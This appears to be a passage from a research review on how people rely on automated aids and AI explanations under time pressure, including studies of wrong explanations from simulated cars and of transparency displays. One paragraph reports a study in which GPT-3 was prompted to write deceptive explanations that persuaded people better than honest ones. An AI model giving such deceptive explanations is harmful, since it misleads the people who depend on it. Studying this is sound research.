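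Rieger and Manzey found a middle case in a later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, published online in 2022. Participants searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people who worked alone, but not of people with the aid. People with the aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone, however much time they had.

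The researchers again tracked the search with the mouse. People searched less when they were short of time. They also searched less when they had the aid, which indicates that they followed its recommendations without checking them thoroughly. Sensitivity can therefore hold steady even when people check less, because the aid can make up for a less thorough search as long as it is right. But a person who has uncovered less of the image is less likely to find a target that the aid has missed.

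People can ask a machine for help more often without believing it more readily. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) had participants plan missile strikes by matching missiles to missions, with an automated planner available to help. The researchers put participants under pressure by changing the time requirements towards the end of the task. Participants then called on the planner significantly more often. Their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly, so they may have used the same methods and handed over more of the work. Because the pressure always came late, practice or fatigue could also have contributed to the increase. The task involved planning rather than perception, and the result is best read as a warning against measuring overreliance by how often people use a machine.

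### Faster answers and more bad advice

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy, speed and overreliance together in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their participants, American crowd workers, played doctors to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so everything needed to find the answer was on the screen. The task was a logic puzzle rather than a perceptual task, and the time scale was closer to a minute than to a few seconds.

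An AI recommended the best medicine on 60 percent of the puzzles, a second-best one on 20 percent and a wrong one on 20 percent. The second-best medicine earned half credit, so the AI scored 70 percent. As its reason, the AI also gave an intermediate symptom that participants could check against the rules. Participants could always choose a different medicine. One group saw the advice with the puzzle, another answered first and could then revise the answer, a third had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of the three.

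In the second and larger experiment, with 316 participants, some people worked without timers and others saw two timers. One showed the time left in the 20-minute session. The other counted down from a "recommended" 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero, but people could keep working after that. The table gives the averages without and with the timers. "Bad advice" means a wrong or second-best medicine.

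| Arrangement | Score | Time per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 s → 44 s | n/a |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 s → 41 s | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 s → 55 s | 36% → 44% |

People who saw the advice first became much faster under the timers and followed considerably more bad advice, but their scores hardly changed. This resembles the invented example. Scores held up partly because half of the bad advice was only second-best, which earned half credit. People who answered before seeing the advice followed less bad advice under the timers than those who saw the advice first, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle.

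Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first gives the better balance of accuracy and speed under time pressure. That conclusion is reasonable if every puzzle matters equally and the goal is good average performance. Applying it to baggage screening would be risky, because accepting a rare wrong output there may matter more than all the time saved.

Unlike most of the people in Rieger and Manzey's experiments, these participants did better on average with the AI than the AI did alone. An AI that gives its best answer only 60 percent of the time is much easier to improve on, and participants could work out the answer from the rules. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft examine whether more transparency would help people under a deadline.

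The first experiment, with 159 participants, switched the timers on and off every five minutes for the same people. It found no significant increase in overreliance under time pressure when the advice came first. The reason seems to be that people who had worked with the timers kept up the faster pace without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Someone who has just worked under time pressure may therefore keep rushing after it ends.

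People also tended to be consistent in how much they overrelied on the advice. Swaroop and colleagues split participants evenly into those who followed more bad advice and those who followed less, and a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second. This held with and without timers in the larger experiment. In the smaller one, the first five minutes predicted later behavior only when people started with timers. That comparison rests on only 41 and 59 people, but it suggests that operators should be assessed under the deadline they will actually face.

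People who followed the AI's bad advice less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI help, while those who followed it more often generally did not. This is partly true by definition, because rejecting bad advice is a large part of scoring well. Swaroop and colleagues therefore grouped people by how often they followed bad advice in the first half of the experiment and compared their scores in the second half, and the result mostly held.

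The cause of this habit is less clear. Personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly. People who are good at the puzzles notice more bad advice, so the stable trait may be skill as much as trust. In an exploratory analysis of people who got the mixed arrangement, making the heavier followers answer before seeing the advice raised their accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 percent under time pressure. The lighter followers did about as well when they saw the advice first, and they were quicker. An organisation could, in principle, use the slower answer-first arrangement only for the people and cases that need it.

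### Advisor or trigger

Explaining why time pressure would make people miss the machine's errors in particular requires an account of how advice affects a decision. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) presents a computational model based on a simulated air traffic task. Each of the 24 participants, mostly young adults, judged whether the aircraft in 2,400 pairs would come too close to each other. They had 8 seconds per pair and an aid for half of the pairs. The aid displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict" beside the aircraft and was right 90 percent of the time. It gave no explanation, and participants could reject its advice but could not redirect the aircraft.

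In the model, each of the two answers has a running total of evidence. The total starts at a random level k and rises at a rate v until it reaches a threshold b. The first total to reach its threshold determines the answer, and the response time is

(b − k)/v + t₀

where t₀ is the time needed to take in the display and press the key. Advice can change the rates in two ways. It can speed up the total for the answer it recommends, which is called excitation, or slow down the total for the other answer, which is called inhibition.

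The difference matters most when the advice is wrong. Suppose that two aircraft really are in conflict and that a total has to rise by 100 units. The display alone raises the "conflict" total by 50 units a second and the "non-conflict" total by 30, so the right answer wins after 2 seconds. Now the aid wrongly advises "non-conflict". If inhibition slows the "conflict" total to 40 units a second, the right answer still wins, but after 2.5 seconds. If excitation instead raises the "non-conflict" total to 55 units a second, the wrong answer wins after about 1.8 seconds. (These numbers are invented, and in the model the rates vary randomly from trial to trial, so advice changes the odds rather than fixing the outcome.)

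The participants' behaviour mostly resembled inhibition. With right advice, they were correct 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent on similar trials without the aid, and they responded about as quickly. With wrong advice, they were correct 73 percent of the time, and their correct responses took an average of 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds without the aid. The fitted model contained strong inhibition and only weak excitation. Inhibition cannot produce an answer without evidence from the display, so they were using the aid as an advisor.

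They also used it well. Weighting the two accuracy figures nine to one gives about 92 percent, slightly above the aid's 90. They rejected 73 percent of the wrong advice and 6 percent of the right advice, a ratio of about 12, and the earlier formula required more than 9. Few workplaces offer such favourable conditions. The aid was no better than the participants, and the researchers had warned them that accepting wrong advice would cost them far more of their bonus than rejecting right advice.

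A follow-up, *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), compared aids that were right 75 and 95 percent of the time. Participants treated the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor. With the more reliable one, the advice itself counted as evidence for the recommended answer, so it came closer to triggering the response. Participants who showed this effect more strongly also said they trusted the aid more. As in the first experiment, correct responses were slower when the advice was wrong than when there was no aid.

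That last finding suggests how a deadline would cause harm. Rejecting wrong advice takes longer than accepting right advice, so a tighter time limit will cut off many rejections while most acceptances still arrive in time. In the invented case above, a limit of 2.2 seconds would leave enough time to reach the right answer without the aid, but not after wrong advice. With a highly reliable aid, the advice can also push a person towards an answer before the display has contributed much to the decision.

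This is only a prediction. The 8-second limit in the first experiment put participants under almost no pressure, since they failed to respond on fewer than 1 in 500 trials. The follow-up compared levels of reliability rather than deadlines.

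## When the explanation itself is wrong

Suppose an automated car stops for a pedestrian but tells its passengers that it is stopping because a cyclist is crossing. The car's perception system may have misclassified the pedestrian as a cyclist, in which case the explanation accurately reports what the car perceived and reveals the misclassification. It is an explanation error only if the car recognised the pedestrian and the software that words the explanations made the mistake.

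A listener deciding what to do next needs to know whether the system misclassified something or only explained itself wrongly, but hears the same words either way. A misclassification could cause bad driving at the next crossing, so a truthful explanation of it is a useful warning. An error in the explanation alone may have no bearing on the driving.

Two experiments used almost exactly this sentence but classified it differently. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya et al., 2024) treated it as a perception error that a detailed explanation exposes. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim et al., 2025) treated it as a wrong reason for a right action. Both experiments created errors by changing the wording of the explanations while a simulated car drove correctly, so they are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Neither included a car that drove badly because it had misperceived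 something.

### Passengers who could only listen

The 39 participants in Omeiza and colleagues' experiment were students, university employees and volunteers from a recruitment site. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and took three rides of about four minutes through a simulated city. A voice announced what was on the road ahead and gave the reason whenever the car stopped, moved off or changed lane.

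On one ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal a mistake. The voice called everything from a bicycle to a car a "vehicle", called pedestrians "road users", and mentioned a "traffic sign" without giving the colour of the light. The explanations on the other two rides were specific, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. Typical errors were calling a car a van, or saying that a green light was switched off. To keep the errors realistic, the researchers consulted published figures on how often image classifiers confuse one kind of road user or traffic light with another.

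Passengers could not take over the driving, but they could press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They filled in a questionnaire after each ride. The first three rows of the table give average ratings on 7-point scales.

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
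| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the half-wrong ride than on either of the others, and they pressed the button significantly more often. Average feelings of safety were almost identical on the vague and mostly correct rides, with no significant difference, although according to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made passengers feel less safe.

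The paper also reports no significant difference in perceived safety between the vague and half-wrong rides, although their average ratings are a full point apart. The rankings used in that test imply a p-value of about 0.06 after correction for multiple comparisons, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This result does not show that the two rides felt equally safe.

The paper reports that passengers' wish to take over differed significantly between the vague and half-wrong rides (p = 0.017). But that figure appears to lack the correction that the researchers applied to anxiety, which would raise it to about 0.05 and make the result borderline. The two rides with specific explanations did not differ significantly on this measure. Seven passengers mentioned wanting control after the half-wrong ride, compared with two after each of the others, which gives some support to the idea that errors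 made them want it.

Most passengers evidently noticed that something was wrong, because 25 of the 39 described the explanations as implausible on the ride where half of them were wrong. The number of individual errors they noticed is unknown. Even if every button press was a response to a wrong explanation, they responded to fewer than five of the 12. The presses are not a detection rate, because passengers may have noticed other errors without being troubled by them, and they also pressed the button on the ride with a single error.

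One passenger on the half-wrong ride wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking the car's decisions. Such checking is a nuisance for a passenger, but it is more or less an operator's job. Another passenger found the vague ride reassuring because general words such as "vehicle" were always correct, which made the car seem to understand its surroundings better. An operator who heard only those words would lose a chance to learn about misclassifications. The experiment cannot show whether operators would use that chance well, because nobody in it could intervene.

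Each kind of explanation was also given on a different route, so differences between the routes may have affected the ratings. The study included no ride without explanations, so the results cannot show whether a half-wrong commentary is worse than none.

### Wrong reasons for good driving

Kaufman and colleagues recruited 232 people in the United States, partly through a pool of undergraduates, and showed them online videos of a simulated car. Each person saw three versions of each of nine traffic situations. The videos lasted 10 to 30 seconds, and the car drove identically in all three versions of a situation.

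Only the explanation differed between versions of a video. In one video, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". A second version had the right action but the wrong reason, with a cyclist in place of the pedestrian. In the third, both were wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road", while the car was slowing down.

| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
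|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The wrong reason alone accounts for almost two thirds of the total loss of confidence in the driving. This doesn't show that reasons matter more than descriptions of the action, because the researchers tested a wrong description only together with a wrong reason. They left out a version with a wrong description and a right reason because they thought it implausible.

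Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that participants rated the same driving lower when the explanation was wrong, but this may have been reasonable. Someone who hears "cyclist" when a pedestrian is crossing has some reason to doubt the car's perception, and 20 seconds of good driving is not much evidence against that doubt. The lower rating is justified if the driving and the explanation depend on the same perception, but may not be if a separate program words the explanations. Kaufman and colleagues suggest giving passengers separate indicators for the driving and explanation systems, but warn that this could mislead people if the systems are connected.

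The possible consequences of an error also affected the ratings. The researchers sorted the wrong descriptions of the car's actions by whether the car would have crashed if it had done what the explanation described. When the described action would have ended in a crash, confidence in the driving fell by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction with the explanation by a further 0.46. Comfort fell by 0.38, which was not quite significant. The preference for taking control did not change significantly, but very few people wanted to rely on the car after any wrong description of its action, so willingness to rely on it could not fall much further.

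The danger of the situation is distinct from the danger of the misdescribed action. Participants rated how risky and how difficult each situation would be in real life. The two ratings usually rose together, but the analysis separated their effects. Each extra point of risk lowered comfort by 0.43 points and confidence by 0.22. It also made people less willing to rely on the car, but each extra point of difficulty made them more willing, perhaps because they doubted they would do any better themselves.

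The effect of a wrong reason also depended on these ratings. It reduced comfort more in difficult situations and less in risky ones, which seems backwards. Comfort may already have been too low in risky situations to fall much further, but then a wrong description of the action should have shown the same pattern, and it did not. The analysis had only 24 situations to separate two closely related ratings, so the finding needs to be replicated before it is used in car design.

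Participants who saw the same event three times with different explanations would almost certainly have noticed the errors, and they only had to say what they would prefer to do. Their general trust in automated cars was about the same after the experiment as before, although they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

### Wrong explanations in tasks that people have to do

Ratings can show that people dislike wrong explanations, but not whether those explanations make people worse at a task. Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested this in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) with four groups of about 40 crowd workers. The workers answered 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate.

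One group had only the videos, and another also saw an AI's answers. A third saw the answers with the AI's actual explanations, which marked the relevant stretches of video and listed the actions, objects and places it had detected. The fourth saw the same answers with explanations taken from other questions. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 questions. Participants gave their own answers, with no time limit, and learned the correct answer after each question.

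People who saw the actual explanations made the fewest errors. Those who saw mismatched explanations did worse than people who saw only the AI's answers and people who had no AI. They also answered faster and agreed with the AI less often than people who saw only its answers.

The falls in accuracy and agreement together reveal something about what went wrong. As before, r is the share of the AI's answers that are right, and F and H are the shares of right and wrong answers that people reject. With only two possible answers,

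accuracy = r(1 − F) + (1 − r)H

agreement = r(1 − F) + (1 − r)(1 − H)

Adding the two removes H:

accuracy + agreement = 2r(1 − F) + (1 − r)

Since r was 0.8 for everyone who saw the AI's answers, accuracy and agreement can both fall only if F rises. People with mismatched explanations must therefore have rejected more of the AI's right answers, which is the opposite of overreliance.

Nourani and colleagues think that these participants lost trust in the AI and were quick to dismiss it. But the mismatched explanations may instead have sent them to the wrong part of the video, much as a miscue sends a screener to the wrong part of a bag. Someone who jumped to the marked segment and saw no orange might answer "no" quickly and with some confidence. That would explain both the speed and the errors without any loss of trust. It also fits the finding that the groups did not differ significantly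 in how accurate they thought the AI was.

Müller and colleagues found a similar harm in simulated quality control at a chocolate factory. Highlights on the real fault helped people, but highlights on a sound area hindered them when the fault was elsewhere. Eye movements showed that people with highlights spent less time searching the rest of the image.

### Who is misled, and when

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) compared right and wrong explanations separately for right and wrong AI answers. (XAI is short for "explainable AI".) The cooking study did not make this comparison, and a single AI supplied all its answers. In the 2023 study, 136 participants, many of them recruited from birdwatching and conservation groups, named the species in 12 photographs. After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation and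 could revise their answer. There was no time limit.

The suggestion was right for six birds and wrong for six, and three birds in each group came with a wrong explanation. For some participants, the explanation was a sentence about the bird's appearance. A wrong sentence described features that the suggested species does not have, such as a grey head on a Cerulean Warbler. Others saw three pictures of supposedly similar birds, and a wrong set contained at least two birds of some other species.

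A short test divided participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. With explanations in sentences, non-experts named 49 percent of the birds correctly when the explanation was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. With pictures, the figures were 49 and 43 percent. The AI was right half the time, and experts outperformed it even when the explanations were wrong.

The larger of those two drops is hard to reconcile with another of the study's measures. Non-experts who started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's right suggestion 89 percent of the time when the accompanying sentence was right and 86 percent when it was wrong. People who adopt 86 percent of right suggestions, and keep right answers that the AI confirms, should score at least 43 percent overall. The results for pictures are easier to reconcile. Non-experts adopted right suggestions 91 percent of the time when the pictures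 were consistent with the suggestions, but only 65 percent when the pictures were not.

Mismatched pictures helped experts resist wrong suggestions. Experts who had the right answer kept it after a wrong AI suggestion 57 percent of the time when the pictures were mismatched, compared with 29 percent when they matched the suggestion. The mismatch apparently made them suspicious. But the AI was wrong half the time, which makes a faulty explanation look more useful as a warning than it would be at an airport checkpoint. With a more accurate AI, most of the suggestions people doubted would be right.

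In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) further analysed a study with 136 participants on the same task. They also found that people's cognitive style, such as a preference for words or pictures, affected how they made decisions with each kind of explanation.

A wrong explanation of correct advice can also do harm that only appears later. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 participants classified buildings by architectural style with the help of an AI and written explanations. When correct advice came with a wrong explanation, participants picked up faulty reasoning from it and did worse, both with the AI and when they later did the task alone.

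A wrong explanation is a particular problem for anyone who oversees a machine. A screener who accepts a correct alarm for a bad reason still handles that bag correctly. But if the screener learns to look for the wrong features, the machine's next miss may be harder to catch. This extrapolates from findings about buildings to bag screening, though screeners do work with the same system long enough to learn from it.

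Other studies disagree about whether bad explanations persuade people or put them off. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave people accurate advice on logic puzzles together with misleading explanations. The explanations influenced participants, in what the researchers call an "XAI halo effect". In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. People who received "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction, were less likely to follow the AI.

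The findings probably conflict partly because some flaws are easier to see than others. The mismatched explanations in the cooking study were plainly about something else, and people rejected the AI's answers along with them. Someone who doesn't know much about architecture can't easily spot a false statement about a building's style. The Eurovision result fits this account less well, because those explanations were meant to sound convincing. Participants tended to follow their own intuition about the songs, so the explanations may have had little influence.

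*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones and did not test degrees of correctness. They also used images, where people's own intuition can make up for a poor explanation. An explanation with one false detail might do less harm than an entirely wrong one because most of it is true, or more harm because it is harder to reject.

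### Fluent explanations and enforced deadlines

Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any conclusion, which makes obvious mismatches less likely. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), about 1,200 people rated whether 20 news headlines or trivia statements were true, then could change their ratings after seeing feedback from an AI. The researchers had prompted GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to write both honest and deceptive explanations, and the deceptive ones were more convincing.

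A model told to deceive may make different errors from one that is mistaken. *Graphionale* (2026) studies errors closer to ordinary mistakes. Participants answered 15 reasoning questions, read a language model's reasoning without an explicit recommendation, and could then revise their answers. For five of the questions, the reasoning led to a wrong answer, and the researchers chose these five to reflect the kinds of error the model actually makes. The study tests whether people can spot bad reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but it does not cover false reasoning that accompanies a right answer.

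Fluent explanations may also affect responses to correct and incorrect advice differently. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 70 to 75 percent, but the share of incorrect advice they overrode stayed at around 40 percent.

Deadlines are largely missing from this research. People in the cooking study had unlimited time, and the bird study's procedure set no limit. The car videos were short, but viewers did not have to do anything before a video ended. Passengers in the simulator heard each explanation as the car moved but had no decision to make.

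A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is an exception. Participants see a claim, an AI's verdict, how certain the AI is, and in most groups an explanation. When time runs out, the evidence and the explanation disappear, and participants have to decide. The experiment varies whether the verdict is right, how certain the AI is, and whether the explanation concerns the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. It does not separately vary whether the explanation is right, so it cannot isolate the effect of a false reason for a correct verdict. The task also involves reading evidence rather than watching a scene.

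A deadline could make wrong explanations either more or less harmful. An operator in a hurry may skip the explanation and look only at the machine's report. But a highlight or a spoken phrase takes almost no time to absorb and much longer to check against the scene. A false one would still influence the decision, and the operator would be less likely to discover that it was false.

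## Whether explanations help people catch errors in time

Even an accurate explanation takes time to read and compare with the scene. Suppose planning software recommends sending a drone along the coast and shows how it estimated the journey time. If the calculation leaves out a storm that is on the map, the operator can tell that the recommendation may be wrong, but only after reading the calculation, looking at the map, and noticing the omission.

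Whether this saves time depends on how long the problem would take without the explanation. If solving it from scratch takes m seconds, reading the explanation takes e, and checking the explanation against the scene takes v, then the explanation makes a full check quicker when

e + v < m

Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator needs 18 seconds to check the system's output unaided, or 10 seconds with an explanation (4 to read it and 6 to verify it). With 25 seconds available, the operator has time for either method. With 12 seconds, a full check is possible only with the explanation, so this is where it should help most. With 8 seconds, neither check can be completed, so the explanation is useless and reading it takes up half the available time.

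An explanation can also come before or after the decision, which changes how much of the operator's time it uses.

| When the explanation comes | Time it takes during the decision | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before, as a warning about where the machine fails | Almost none | Remember the warning and recognise the situation |
| During, as text or a graph | Often several seconds | Read it and compare it with the scene |
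| During, as a highlight on the image | A glance, plus a look at the marked spot | Judge the spot and still search the rest |
| After, as feedback | None | Apply the lesson to later cases |

### Reasoning displays under a deadline

Tatasciore and Loft tested the trade-off in 2024 by varying both the deadline and the explanation. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated recommendation about which of two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) to send on a mission. The aid had either low or high transparency, and the high-transparency version displayed more of its reasoning and predicted outcomes.

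In this research group's task, the better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and each mission weights these factors differently. Hazards such as rain change the figures only if they lie on a vehicle's path. With low transparency, the screen shows how much weight the aid gave to each factor. High transparency adds bar graphs of the aid's calculations, with a symbol for every hazard the aid took into account and the amount that hazard added or subtracted. The symbol is missing if the aid overlooked a hazard, and the amount is wrong if the aid misjudged the hazard's effect.

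The graphs accurately describe a faulty judgement, so they can expose the fault. An overlooked hazard is a little like a machine failing to detect something, although people in this task read symbols and numbers and don't have to recognise anything in a scene.

The shorter deadline made participants less accurate at accepting and rejecting advice and raised their workload. High transparency made them more accurate, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter deadline. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which used the same kind of task, Tatasciore and Loft's participants improved more at accepting correct advice than at rejecting incorrect advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid.

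Twelve seconds may have been too short for a check even with the graphs, which could explain why the graphs didn't soften the effect of the deadline. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 students and members of the public up to 60 seconds per mission. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with a detailed display and 18.0 seconds with a simpler one. The detailed display saved time, but many people still needed more than 12 seconds. The comparison is rough because these participants also had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate, which probably slowed them down.

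Gegoff and colleagues attribute the faster decisions to showing the aid's reasoning with icons and graphs, whereas many earlier studies used text.

### Accepting more good advice without catching more errors

The aid in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment was right on either 65 or 90 percent of missions. When it recommended the right plan, people with the detailed display accepted the plan and correctly judged the information 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the simpler display. Most of this gain came from people with the less reliable aid.

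The detailed display did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong plans. When the aid was 90 percent reliable, people rejected 65 percent of wrong plans with the detailed display and 67 percent with the simpler one. People who had the detailed display and the less reliable aid rejected 76 percent. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people study the display less closely when the aid is usually right, but they did not record where people looked.

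*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the same pattern among 131 undergraduates, who had 25 seconds per mission and an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. High transparency led them to accept more correct advice and decide faster, but not to reject more wrong advice. Their sensitivity (d'), a measure of how well they distinguished correct from wrong advice, still rose because it also depends on how often they rejected correct advice. For example, someone who rejects 70 percent of wrong advice and 12 percent of correct advice has a d' of 1.70. Rejecting only 6 percent of correct advice would raise d' to 2.08, even though the person would catch no more errors.

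The design of the graphs may be partly responsible. For each quality, the high-transparency version puts a green outline around the bar of the vehicle the aid rates as better. The outlines and the recommendation come from the same calculation, so they will tend to agree even when both are wrong. The evidence of a mistake is in the symbols and numbers, which take longer to check. Someone who glanced only at the outlines would decide quickly and accept more advice, but would catch no more errors. This is an inference from the design, and eye tracking could test it.

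Overall accuracy can hide a failure to catch errors, as in the earlier example of a rushed person. In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the aid was right 80 percent of the time. Students accepted 88 percent of its right advice with low transparency and 92 percent with high transparency. At 80 percent reliability, that increase adds about 3 percentage points to overall accuracy, and students would have to reject 16 percentage points less of the wrong advice to cancel the gain. They rejected slightly less of it with high transparency, but the difference was not significant, and their sensitivity did not improve.

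*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* raised a related objection to earlier studies, which had found that explanations helped only where the AI alone did better than both the person and the best team. In those cases, people could improve just by agreeing with the AI more. The paper tested an AI about as accurate as the participants and found that the AI's help still improved results, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

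Evidence is mixed on whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes experiments in which more transparency improved both acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice. But a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues found that people rejected wrong advice less often as transparency increased.

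In a related experiment, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, let participants check the aid's advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Participants with a more transparent aid used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time without reducing accuracy. That is fair if the operator can put the saved time to better use, but the display did not help participants catch more errors. Participants did check more and reject more wrong advice when a bad decision would cost them more money.

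### Getting people to check at the right moment

If the machine indicated which cases were doubtful, an operator who can't check everything could check only those. In the 2024 study with 131 undergraduates, about half saw each recommendation labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which the researchers had told them meant 90 and 60 percent. People with the labels did no better overall than people without them. They did pay attention to the labels, and after "somewhat confident" they took longer and rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice.

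A label of this kind is hard to use. By the earlier formula, overruling advice that is right 60 percent of the time helps only if the person rejects wrong advice more than 1.5 times as often as right advice. The lower label makes checking more worthwhile but doesn't justify rejecting the advice unchecked. In a 2006 study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter, a low-confidence label was more informative because advice carrying it was right only 25 percent of the time. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

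Confidence labels might also be more useful to busy people. In some earlier studies where graded alarms helped, participants had a second task, which left them less time to check each alarm. Participants in the 2024 study had no second task.

General reminders seem to do little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in the aid was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not improve accuracy, although higher transparency did. Such a message doesn't tell people what to look for, and people with a 12-second deadline can't slow down.

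Tatasciore and colleagues let people choose when to see the detailed display. Their first experiment gave 73 students up to 24 seconds per decision, and their second gave 88 students up to 30 seconds. The students asked for the display on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, even though asking caused no delay. In the second experiment, 21 students never asked for it. Having the choice did not make people more accurate than always having the same display.

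In the first experiment, students asked for explanations more often when they expected a mission to be difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Choosing by difficulty is risky because the aid can also make mistakes on missions that look easy. Letting people choose may still save time. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who requested information as needed decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, with similar accuracy.

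Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced an AI, need less reading than graphs and are quick to check because they lie directly on top of the image. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) describes an experiment in which workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. Some workers saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw a heatmap. The heatmaps improved their performance, and a second experiment tested heatmaps on a medical inspection task. Heatmaps are likely to be less useful when the AI misses a defect, because they may not highlight the right spot, and a misplaced highlight can mislead.

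### When more reasoning makes people complacent

More detailed explanations could lead people to catch fewer errors if they sometimes treat an explanation as a reason to stop checking. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* with a simulated convoy of three vehicles. An automated agent suggested route changes, which participants could accept or reject while also watching for targets. The researchers varied how much of its reasoning the agent displayed and measured complacency largely by how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

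In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not the alternative. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but when the agent gave more information that was ambiguous, they became more complacent again and performed worse. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing the agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more.

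The extra information in the first experiment was also ambiguous, so either its amount or its ambiguity could have caused the harm. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that there is an ideal amount of explanation. The second experiment suggests that an agent's reasoning helps most when it gives operators information they can't see for themselves. This is a problem for catching errors, because operators in that position are also the least able to check whether the reasoning is right.

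In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (2025), Dutta, Josan and colleagues had 30 people use an AI of high, medium or low accuracy to diagnose anomalies. Each person completed one session with explanations and one without. They performed better with explanations and reported greater trust, confidence and situational awareness. The AI's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust.

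Explanations raised trust, and bad advice did not appear to lower it. That would be a poor combination for an operator, but the experiment was better suited to detecting the effect of explanations than the effect of accuracy. It tested explanations by comparing each person with themselves, but tested accuracy by comparing three small groups of different people. It measured performance by the number of correct diagnoses and the time they took, so the improvement could have come from following good advice, rejecting bad advice, or both.

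### Warnings given beforehand

An explanation given in advance leaves the whole decision period free for looking at the scene, but its effect depends on what it leads people to expect. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, asked 60 adults to play the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a large picture map for about a minute. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as one with a comet on it, but could not stop the robot or pause the game. Half of them also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. (In fact, it followed a fixed path and did not sense where it was.)

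Each person watched three runs. In the first two, people who had heard the extra sentence paid more attention to the game, judging by their key presses and how often they lost. The sentence gave them a reason to expect few errors, which may explain why they watched the robot less. The difference disappeared by the third run, probably because everyone had learned what the robot did. The questionnaires did not detect these changes in attention.

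In *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) told some participants beforehand where an AI could make errors. These participants did better than others who used the same AI without the warning, particularly when the AI was wrong. After using the AI, they trusted it no less than the others did. A second experiment made the task more demanding and added a group with no AI. Participants did better with AI support than without it.

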